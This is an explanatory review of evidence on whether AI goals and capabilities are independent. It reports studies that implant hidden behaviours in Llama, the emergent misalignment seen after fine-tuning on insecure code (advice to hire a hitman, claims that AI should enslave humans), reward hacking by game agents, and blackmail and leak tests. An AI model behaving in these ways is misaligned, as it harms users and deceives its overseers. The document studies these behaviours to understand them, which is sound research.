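1. During training, the system observes how its actions change the world. It learns a list of *d* numbers, B(*s*), that summarises the ways of reaching each state *s*. It also learns a list F(*s*, *a*, *z*) that summarises where it will go if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy with the label *z*. Combining the two lists gives an estimate of how much time it will spend in any given state, with later time counting for less.
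2. After training, a user supplies a reward function *r*. The system calculates *r*(*s*) × B(*s*) for a large sample of states and takes the average. This average is the label *z* for that reward.
3. In each situation, the system takes the action for which F(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z* is largest. This number estimates the total reward that will follow.

Step 2 replaces training for the new task. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the representation is perfect, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward function. They tried the method in mazes, in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and on a simulated robot arm.

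The system does practise pursuing goals during training, using randomly chosen labels that each correspond to a made-up reward. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free". A later user therefore picks one of the many goals the system has practised, rather than converting it from one goal to another.

Engineers now call such systems behavioural foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one as a model that, "for a given dynamical system", produces near-optimal policies for any reward function with little or no extra computation. The quoted restriction is important because each model controls one kind of body in one kind of environment.

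In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Meta Motivo, to control a simulated human body, using about 29 hours of recorded human movement. They then gave it 45 reward functions for actions such as jumping and moving forward. On average, it scored 61% as high as agents they had trained from scratch for each reward, and a larger version scored 72% as high. However, 50 people who watched clips of the original model and the specially trained agents judged that the two succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often.

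Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, did the same with a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. After training, they gave it rewards for moving at a certain speed, raising its wrists, sitting or crouching. They also added rewards together to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. *I-BFM* (2026) extends the approach to objects, so that rewards given after training can produce carrying, pushing or kicking without training for those tasks.

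### Which rewards fail

These models do not handle every reward equally well. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that if *d* is smaller than the number of state-action pairs, the model's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. A continuous world has infinitely many states, so there this applies to every model that can be built. They also found that the original training method did not converge to the right answer in a world with only three states and three actions. A simpler version did converge to its own target, and scored 24% better on average across ten groups of tasks.

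Rewards that depend on rare states cause particular trouble. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, trace this to the usual way of turning a reward into a label, which minimizes average squared error. Suppose one state in 1,000 is worth 1 point and the rest are worth nothing. A model that treats every state as worthless has an average squared error of only 0.001, even though it misses the goal completely. Their method puts more weight on distinguishing high-reward states from low-reward ones. The table shows models' success rates on some tasks with rare rewards, averaged over five ways of representing the world.

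| Task | Usual method | Tu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Walk a four-legged body through a medium maze | 65.9% | 79.2% |
| Walk it through a large maze | 43.2% | 53.6% |
| Move one cube | 38.9% | 44.7% |
| Move two cubes | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Average of all nine tasks | 28.7% | 35.1% |

Some of these tasks are hard, so a low score does not always mean that receiving the goal late hurt the model's performance. With one of the five representations, Tu and colleagues' method succeeded 39.1% of the time, compared with 37.7% for a system trained specifically to reach goals. The new method improved performance on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks with more frequent rewards.

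Models also do badly when a reward requires behaviour unlike their training data. Meta Motivo performs poorly on movements on the ground, and Li and colleagues say their robot's abilities depend on the motions it learned from. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that most methods also need the reward as a list of states with their scores. If the reward exists only as a user's reactions, the system has to try things out to discover it.

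So the known failures involve rewards that are rare, unfamiliar or hard to represent. None of these studies reports that harmful or pointless objectives are harder to pursue than useful ones, but none tested for such a difference. A reward for kicking and a reward for carrying are both functions of where the body and the object are.

Part of the objective also stays fixed. While training the humanoid models, the engineers rewarded human-like movement as well as progress on the task, and Li and colleagues added penalties for movements that could damage the robot. The resulting habits remain when a user supplies a new reward. Viewers found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like than those of the specially trained agents in 83% of comparisons, and less human-like in 4%.

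Heylighen describes the same effect on a larger scale in language models, which learn human values along with human knowledge. But the specially trained agents had learned from the reward alone, without any recordings of people, and got higher scores. Human habits were therefore not necessary for competence, at least in this setting.

### The reversed drug-design program

Rewards for crouching or walking backwards are morally neutral. In a better-known case, researchers replaced a clearly good objective with a clearly bad one. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used software that proposed molecules that might become medicines and penalised those it predicted would be toxic. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited the company to discuss how such technology could be misused. To prepare, the company's researchers reversed the penalty so that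 the software rewarded predicted toxicity.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software proposed 40,000 molecules within hours. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* gives the running time as less than six hours. Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, said the procedure "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The researchers made none of the molecules and decided not to analyse the results further.

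The case illustrates why the same skill can serve opposite ends. A program needs some ability to recognise poisons in order to steer away from them, and the same ability can be used to steer towards them. A program without that ability would be worse at designing both medicines and poisons.

The program only predicted that the molecules would be toxic. The company tested none of them, so the result doesn't show how well the program would have done in practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly showed that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. This is an important doubt about the danger of weapons, but it matters less for the orthogonality thesis, because turning a proposed molecule into a working product is a separate problem for medicines too.

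A more serious limitation is that the program was a tool that ranked molecules by a score and had no plans of its own. Only the researchers had an aim, which was to give a warning. That purpose was not entirely neutral, but the warning concerned human misuse, and the company had built the software to find treatments. Reversing part of a score reverses what a search looks for, whatever the researchers' motives.

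### Dung's argument from reinforcement learning

Dung thinks that present AI research already gives some reason to believe that goals and intelligence are independent. Dung's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Most of the leading AI systems go through some form of reinforcement learning, including commercial language models.
2. In standard reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward function that people specify from outside.
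3. For more or less any reward function, a system can learn to maximise it extremely well.
4. If such systems have goals in roughly the sense in which a superintelligence would, the reward function determines the final goal.

It would follow that a system's final goal can vary independently of its skill. Dung's best evidence is the behaviour of systems whose designers specified the wrong reward. Game-playing systems often find ways to collect points without playing as intended, for example by going round in circles for ever. They can do this with superhuman skill and still not adopt the objective their designers had in mind.

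One of Dung's conditions for the argument is that rewards must not be too sparse. Suppose a learner gets a reward only after choosing correctly among four actions 20 times in a row. There are 4<sup>20</sup> (about 1.1 trillion) possible sequences, so a learner that tried them at random would probably never find the reward. Exploration like Jin and colleagues' can solve this problem in a small world, because the learner looks for every reachable state whether or not it contains a reward.

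A more important condition, which Dung leaves open, is that a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks under a wide range of rewards. A robot rewarded for standing in a corner will learn to do that and probably little else. If only certain rewards can produce broad ability, then a broadly able system trained this way could have only certain goals.

Behavioural foundation models may avoid this problem because they acquire their skills before they receive the reward. A robot trained this way can stand in a corner on request without losing the ability to walk. This approach has worked for controlling a body, but whether it could work for general intelligence remains open.

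Dung also doubts that the argument applies to systems trained in other ways. In pure supervised learning, a system learns to reproduce correct answers, and some philosophers think such a system cannot have goals.

### Is a new reward a new final goal?

Dung's fourth step is conditional because it depends on what counts as a goal. He uses a modest notion, on which a system has a goal if it shows a certain pattern of behaviour. By that standard, the hospital robot changes its goal when it receives the saboteur's reward. Someone could object that its real goal was always to maximise whatever score it received. Both descriptions predict the same movements, so the robot's route can't show which is correct.

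How a system responds when someone tries to change its reward matters more. Häggström expects a paperclip maximiser to resist, but Meta Motivo accepts every new reward. It cannot resist because the states it plans over describe the position and movement of its own body, and include neither the user nor the label that controls its behaviour.

These models therefore show that the same skills can serve many objectives. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis also requires that an agent could understand its own situation, realise that its goal was strange, and still keep that goal, which these models do not show.

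A different problem with systems trained on a single reward is that their behaviour in training may not show which goal they have learned. If a robot earns points for reaching a charger that always stands beside a red wall, it may learn to look for the charger or for red walls, and nobody can tell which until someone moves the charger. Similarly, the game-playing system that goes round in circles might be pursuing points, or it might just have acquired a habit of circling. If goals are patterns of behaviour, as Dung suggests, one has to watch the system in new conditions to find out what its goals are, because reading the reward function is not enough.

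### From narrow skills to general ones

A critic of the thesis could accept every result so far. Müller and Cannon grant the thesis for instrumental intelligence and reject it only for general intelligence, which includes the ability to consider whether a goal is worth having. None of these systems has that ability. They also have no understanding of ethics, so the results can't show whether understanding morality motivates a system to act morally.

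Jin and colleagues define the world by its states, actions and probabilities, and then add the reward separately. Critics may dispute this separation too. Because the theorem treats facts and rewards as separate by definition, it cannot refute Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to evidence and to morality have a common root. It does show that, where the separation holds, a system can learn the facts without a goal, using a limited amount of extra experience.

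The engineers' difficulties are a better guide to what might happen in richer environments. Touati and Ollivier warn that preparing for every possible reward may be too general an aim in a large environment. They recommend telling the system which features future rewards will depend on, such as the player's position in Ms. Pac-Man. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that training without guidance works well for simple bodies but poorly for complicated, unstable ones, so they added recordings of people. Both approaches make the problem manageable by narrowing the range of behaviour or goals that the system has to prepare for.

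That fits the more modest part of Heylighen's argument, that a capable system needs some sense of what is relevant. If the pattern continues, people may be able to build very general systems with many different goals, but these would be a smaller share of all possible goals than the hospital robot could accept. The pattern is no evidence that the remaining goals would be the decent ones, because the humanoid models needed information about how bodies move, which someone who wanted a robot to kick people would also need.

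None of this bears on the independence claim. The researchers chose the rewards to test what the systems could do, so the rewards are not evidence of which goals the most capable AI systems tend to have. No one has given a robot of this kind the breadth of knowledge that Dung's open question is about, either. Among existing systems, language models come closest to learning a broad ability before their final objective, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before their developers train them to behave in a particular way.

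## Language models fine-tuned toward other aims

Researchers can test the buildability claim fairly directly by fine-tuning copies of one capable language model towards different aims and checking whether the copies are still capable. The test succeeds only if the behaviour changes, the copies remain capable, and there is some reason to call the new behaviour an aim. Most studies establish only one or two of these conditions.

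### Fourteen dispositions in one model

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried an unusually wide range of dispositions in *AuditBench*. They wanted models with known faults to compare tools for finding hidden behaviour. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes), each with one of 14 behaviours.

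Some behaviours resemble aims or loyalties. One group of versions withholds information from users who might harm animals, another argues against AI regulation when specific laws come up, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A fourth steers conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached to it. Other behaviours are more like manners, such as flattering everyone, becoming much more cheerful as a conversation goes on, or defending the dignity of inanimate objects.

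The team implanted each behaviour in two ways:

1. **Demonstrations.** They told a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to play a fictional AI called PRISM-4 that had the chosen behaviour, and collected 3,000 conversations that showed it clearly. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations and trained Llama to reproduce the AI's side of all 6,000.
2. **Descriptions.** They generated 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which evaluators had observed PRISM-4 behaving this way, and trained Llama on those instead. The documents described the behaviour and did not give Llama conversations to imitate. Even so, when a later instruction told Llama that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

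Both methods left Llama's original weights alone and trained a small addition to them, using a common technique called LoRA. In a typical layer, a model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, W. LoRA replaces W with

W + BA

where B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. The team set the narrow side of B and A to 64, so together they would contain about 1 million numbers, or 1.6% as many. The same original weights therefore underlie all 56 versions, and only the additions differ.

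Every version showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did in scenarios designed to bring it out. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, without knowing what to look for. Its success rate across all the behaviours was only 35.5%, and some behaviours appear only when a particular subject comes up. The team also made versions of a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, so the methods are not specific to Llama.

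There is less evidence that the models kept their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of the 56 versions on four tests of instruction following, and on average the three kept 95.4% of the original's performance. Fine-tuning also sometimes led the models to invent facts they could not have known, such as PRISM-4's number of parameters, and to wander off the subject. They occasionally produced inappropriate content, including a sexual term in an answer unrelated to sex.

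The three versions were one that became more cheerful, one that promoted itself, and one that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The team did not run this check on the versions attached to animals or to Russia. Following instructions is only one part of instrumental intelligence, and the tests did not cover long-term planning. So the study is good evidence that one method can produce many dispositions, but weaker evidence that the method leaves ability intact.

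### Is playing PRISM-4 having a goal?

Sheshadri and colleagues describe their models as role-playing PRISM-4. During the tests, a standing instruction identified each model as PRISM-4 but did not mention the behaviour. The model must therefore have learned the behaviour in training, though perhaps only as a fact about a character. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list several possible causes of behaviour that looks purposeful. A model might be following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, using a shortcut that training rewarded, or pursuing a genuine goal. Its output often fits more than one of these causes.

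The assigned identity alone is not a good reason to dismiss the result. Developers also train ordinary chatbots to behave as a particular assistant, and often give them instructions about who they are. If a system playing an assigned character cannot have goals, then an ordinary chatbot has no goal of being helpful either. Even then, fine-tuning would replace one role with another, and the same abilities would serve both. A model that played a Russian agent in every conversation with a foreign ministry could also do much of the damage a real agent would.

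A better test is whether the model finds new ways to get the same result. Suppose the animal-welfare version were managing a farm's accounts and could protect the animals only by delaying a payment. A model that wanted to protect animals might notice this option, but one that had only learned to withhold information would have nothing to withhold. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether their models displayed the trained behaviours, not whether they would find new ways to pursue the same ends.

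Dung's modest notion of a goal as a pattern of behaviour fits some of the 14 versions better than others. A model that steers many different conversations towards emotional attachment can fairly be said to have a goal, because it chooses different words to bring about the same result. The case is weak for a model that becomes more cheerful, since its cheerfulness isn't aimed at any further result. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis requires a system to keep its aim after reflecting on it, and none of the versions had to do this.

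### A narrow task with broad effects

Sheshadri and colleagues chose each behaviour and trained for it, but in a better-known experiment, a model changed in ways nobody had planned. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer was code with a security flaw, given without any warning or comment.

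As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests. But it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team had first reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow bad task.

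To measure it, they asked the models eight open-ended questions many times and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. They counted scores below 30 as misaligned and left out answers that made little sense. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

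Two controls help to explain the result. In one, the training answers contained secure code. In the other, the code was just as flawed, but the user had asked for insecure code, for example for educational purposes. Neither produced similar misalignment. The second control is especially useful because it changed only the apparent intention, from sabotaging the user's program to helping with a lesson. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the intention its training examples imply, as well as to their content.

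Training on lists of numbers can have a similar effect. The team told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but mainly on test questions formatted like the training data, so calling this misalignment "broad" would overstate it.

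### Why the result cuts both ways

Emergent misalignment supports the buildability claim in one respect. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples turned a capable and generally well-behaved model into one that sometimes recommended murder in clear and relevant prose. The model lost some of its conventional values but kept much of its competence, although Heylighen may be right that the two arrive together. Gupta and colleagues note that the 2025 report found little decline on some standard tests of ability.

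The result also shows that traits can change together. Training GPT-4o on insecure code also led it to praise Nazi ideology, which nobody had trained it to do. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, and unrelated questions then activated it. If fine-tuning often works this way, engineers are partly choosing among kinds of character familiar from human writing. They may find it hard to change one value without changing others, which would limit the range of goals they could give a model.

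However, this does not connect good values with intelligence, because the traits that changed together were attitudes and ways of treating people. Although the model's vices appeared together, they still count against the view that intelligence prevents vice, since the model did not lose its ability when it acquired them.

The experiment is weak evidence about final goals in particular. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". The model gave acceptable answers most of the time, and the experiment gives no reason to think it was working towards AI rule when it wasn't talking about it. A paperclip maximiser would have to pursue its goal much more consistently.

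The team also found a stronger effect in more capable models. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5. It suggests that inferring a malicious intention from examples takes fairly advanced reasoning. If so, more capable models would be easier to misalign with this kind of data, contrary to what we would expect if capability protected good values. Later studies disagree about how general this pattern is.

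### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They point out that Betley's team had selected the original eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the misalignment rate was 6%, not 20%.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences that did not invite a harmful ending, and had each model complete each one three times. One began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they had trusted. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship, and after training on insecure code, it had the speaker threaten the person with a gun. They compared the insecure version with the secure one rather than with the original model, because any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse.

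The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, whose rate of misaligned completions rose by 13.4 percentage points. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three showed it in one run and seven in neither. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, so size could account for about 45% of the variation (0.67<sup>2</sup>). This calculation relies on an estimate of GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has not published.

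They also saved copies of the models during training to see when the misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before there was any significant difference in its other behaviour. In the seven runs that eventually produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill by the last saved copy before it appeared. The narrow skill can therefore be separated from the broader misalignment to some extent, and engineers who stop training early may be able to teach the skill without most of the misalignment.

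This is encouraging, but Schreiber and Goldstein chose each stopping point by looking at the misalignment scores, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that nothing had changed. Betley and colleagues had tracked a 32-billion-parameter model during training and concluded that early stopping was unlikely to solve the problem. The 93% measures how well the models had learned to write insecure code, not whether they had kept their other abilities.

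### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

A model that gives bad advice may have acquired bad aims or become less competent. To tell these apart, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues developed the EMERGE benchmark at ETH Zürich (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested the 104 resulting models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, flattery of the user's mistaken views, and hostility to humans.

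They left out questions about the training data's subject, so a model trained to give bad medical advice was not counted as misaligned for giving more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither the subject matter nor the wording of the test questions can explain the effect.

Some behaviours were common even before fine-tuning, so the researchers measured how much of the remaining room for deterioration a model had used up:

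Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate afterwards. An increase from 60% to 80% gives 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, as does an increase from 0% to 50%. They measured ability separately, using science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction-following tests. The table gives averages over all 13 datasets, with changes in ability and coherence in percentage points.

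| Model | Misalignment shift (Δ) | Change in ability | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

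Two models lost more than five points of ability. One, Ministral-3-14B, also changed most in behavior, so part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability, and its behavior changed less than that of Llama-3.3-70B, which lost only 1.7 points. Llama, which Sheshadri and colleagues also used, behaved considerably worse here after fine-tuning but remained about as good at questions with checkable answers. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without much changing its ability.

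The separation isn't clean, because fine-tuning changed more than Llama's values. The model also gave fewer coherent answers, and the researchers could score behaviour only on the coherent ones. They trained each combination just once, so another run might give different figures.

Fine-tuning changed almost nothing in Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers suggest that the model's unusual design may be responsible, since their version of LoRA adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. If they are right, how easily people can change a model's aims depends partly on whether the method suits the model.

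Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between susceptibility and size, but this can be reconciled with Schreiber and Goldstein's findings. None of the models in the EMERGE study had more than 70 billion parameters, and insecure code alone produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, on average across the eight models. That fits the findings of Schreiber and Goldstein, who mostly used code and found a consistent effect only in much larger models. Other data, such as false or sycophantic answers, had stronger effects on the smaller models.

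The study also found that the bundles differ between models. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same score on Betley's questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. One model may have become more deceptive and the other more prejudiced. Different fine-tuning data can therefore give a model different faults, rather than simply making it more or less evil overall.

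### The effects of harmless training

Gupta and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind EMERGE, argue that studies of misalignment often fail to rule out more mundane explanations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but peculiar datasets. One contained expressions of unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The other contained correct answers to ordinary questions, with added references to excrement, such as manure or medical stool samples.

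After training on unpopular tastes, 54 of the model's 918 coherent answers to Betley's questions counted as misaligned (5.88%). After training on the second dataset, 47 of 1,039 did (4.52%). An earlier study of training on deliberately misaligned code had reported 4.01%. A low rate of misalignment in a small model is therefore not enough to show that it has adopted bad aims, because any unusual training may disrupt its earlier behavior. The rate also depended on the scoring, ranging from 3.7% to 12.9% when the team applied different judges and cut-offs to the same answers.

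This does not account for the larger effects. Training GPT-4o on secure code did not produce the 20% rate that followed insecure code, and EMERGE's controls were close to zero. Those controls used less strange harmless data and gentler training than Gupta and colleagues, who set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times higher and went through the data three times instead of once. Their result therefore fits the suggestion that too much training is part of the problem.

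Some of the change may be forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier, including how to behave safely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility and provide some support for it. They trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers led to broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated led to more. Good answers should not teach bad aims, so something besides imitation probably contributed to the misalignment.

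Forgetting cannot fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which has not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into a well-behaved assistant and so had no such training to forget. The base model gave far more misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. Even where forgetting is the right explanation, it suggests that a model can lose its good behaviour while keeping most of its ability. This counts against the view that the two depend on each other, though a model that has only lost its restraint has not gained a new aim.

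### Retuning for business and politics

Some of the clearest cases of deliberately changing a model's aims come from people who were not studying AI risk. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, made *R1 1776* by modifying DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from a Chinese company. The original model avoided subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Perplexity wanted to use the model's reasoning, but wrote in a blog post that it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", as eWeek reports.

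*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that experts identified about 300 censored topics and the company collected 40,000 prompts about them. The company then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers that included the kind of step-by-step reasoning R1 normally produces. On a test of 1,000 sensitive prompts, the original model censored about 85% of its answers, while the new version censored none.

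Perplexity also compared the two versions' abilities, and they scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other on a general knowledge test, a reading test and a set of mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, the new version scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%, a gap of about a third of one problem out of 30. Perplexity had a commercial reason to report no loss of ability, but anyone can download both models and repeat the tests.

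A company with no interest in proving the orthogonality thesis changed how a very capable model handled politics, with almost no effect on its measured reasoning. But the change was narrow. R1 1776 answers questions that the original evaded, which is a different policy about what to say and may not involve a different final goal.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, moved one model in opposite directions. Rozado, who works at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, first gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and found that most of them leaned left on most of the tests. He then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make three versions of GPT-3.5:

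| Version | Main sources | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by authors such as Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 extracts, 7.6 million tokens |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by authors such as Roger Scruton | 31,848 extracts, 6.8 million tokens |
| DepolarizingGPT | A think tank's work on combining left-wing and right-wing views | 14,293 extracts, 17.1 million tokens |

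(A token is a word or part of a word.) All three also learned from answers that GPT-3.5 had generated for this purpose. On the questionnaires, the first model moved left, the second moved right, and the third ended up nearer the centre. Rozado's later paper, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), found that left-wing and right-wing models also wrote policy recommendations that matched their leanings, which suggests that such models learn more than which box to tick. *PoliTune* (2024) likewise used separate left-leaning and right-leaning datasets to fine-tune language models.

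Rozado's experiment is useful evidence because it worked in both directions. Studies of emergent misalignment mostly show a model getting worse, which could be a kind of damage, but damage is a poor explanation when similar amounts of text move the same model politically left or right. However, Rozado reports no test of the versions' general ability, so his experiment can't show that this ability survived. Both political outlooks are also common in human writing, so success with them doesn't show that the same method could instil an aim that hardly any human has had.

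In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for political differences among models that companies had already released. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each model its own descriptions in new conversations and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view each figure. A user might ask a model to describe Edward Snowden, so this method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is.

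American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese. The Chinese models mostly gave better ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Language was part of the reason, because the same model's judgements changed when researchers asked in another language. American models also differed from one another, as did Chinese models.

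The study shows that developers in different places have produced working models with different political outlooks. It does not isolate the cause, because the models differed in training text, design and fine-tuning, and Buyl and colleagues changed none of these themselves. They also did not compare the models' general ability, so the results provide little evidence about whether outlook and ability are connected.

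### Who ran the studies and why

The broadest attempts to give models bad or unusual dispositions come from inside the AI risk community. The institutions behind AuditBench included Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Betley's co-authors included staff of Truthful AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the British government's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, supported two of the authors with a grant.

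University groups then repeated and criticised the work on emergent misalignment. They were studying a safety problem, so they are not wholly outside the AI risk community, but several of their findings make the effect look less common or less mysterious. Schreiber and Goldstein still found the effect in GPT-4o, which is better support than another result from the original team would be.

Among those clearly outside the AI risk community, Perplexity measured ability but made only a narrow change. Rozado made a broader change but did not report a test of ability. Outside support for the buildability claim is therefore partial.

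| Study | Who ran it | Why | Outside the AI risk community? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Anthropic, its fellowship programme, MATS and the University of Freiburg | To compare tools for finding hidden behaviour | No |
| Betley and colleagues | AI safety organisations and several universities | To understand an unexpected safety problem | No |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | To find out how common the problem is and how to avoid it | Partly |
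| Domingues and colleagues | ETH Zürich | To measure the problem more reliably | Partly |
| Gupta and colleagues | ETH Zürich | To argue for stronger evidence in misalignment research | Partly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Research institutes in Tübingen, and Meta | To explain why narrow training has broad effects | Partly |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | To use a Chinese model's reasoning without its censorship | Yes |
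| Rozado | Otago Polytechnic | To study political bias in chatbots | Yes |
| Buyl and colleagues | Ghent University and the Public University of Navarre | To compare the political outlooks of popular models | Yes |

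## Whether more capable models end up with the same aims

Fine-tuning can give copies of one model different dispositions without much changing their abilities, which supports the buildability claim. The independence claim, that you can infer little or nothing about a model's aims from its capability, concerns the models that developers actually train. Researchers have to compare many models to test this claim, and most comparisons so far measure behavior, which is only indirect evidence of a model's aims.

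### How to compare models

Researchers usually give each model one score for capability and another for some kind of good conduct, then check whether the two go together. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, does this by comparing each model's place in two league tables. If *n* is the number of models, *d* is the difference between a model's two places, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> / [*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1)]

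ρ is 1 if the two tables have the same order and −1 if they have opposite orders. If capability and conduct are unrelated, ρ should be close to 0. But ρ could also be near 0 if conduct improves with capability up to a point and then gets worse.

A correlation between models' capability and their aims can be misleading, because the company that builds the strongest models may also do the most safety training. Comparing models from the same developer reduces this problem, though a company's priorities may change between releases.

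A safety test can also turn out to measure ability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this when they examined four safety tests for AI agents. One, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Models' official scores correlated at 0.76 with their results on a general knowledge test, but their success at recognising harmless records correlated at only 0.16. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would get an official score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models.

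Another test, AgentHarm, can favour weak models because it gives agents harmful tasks and counts failed attempts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score, though it scored second-lowest of 18 models on difficult science questions.

### Blackmail and leaks

Wang and colleagues also used a test that comes closer to measuring aims. They recorded 100 decisions by each model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone or leak information. They then compared how often each model avoided these actions with its scores on general knowledge and science.

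Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and safe behaviour was about −0.45, so more capable models tended to behave less safely. Adding 19 more models weakened the correlation to −0.16. The 95% intervals were wide, running from −0.85 to +0.09 for the original 21 models and from −0.54 to +0.22 for all 40. These results are compatible with capability and safe behaviour being unrelated, but also with a moderate tendency for more capable models to behave less safely.

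The correlations within single developers varied enormously.

| Developer | Models | Correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | −0.90 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | | −0.14 |

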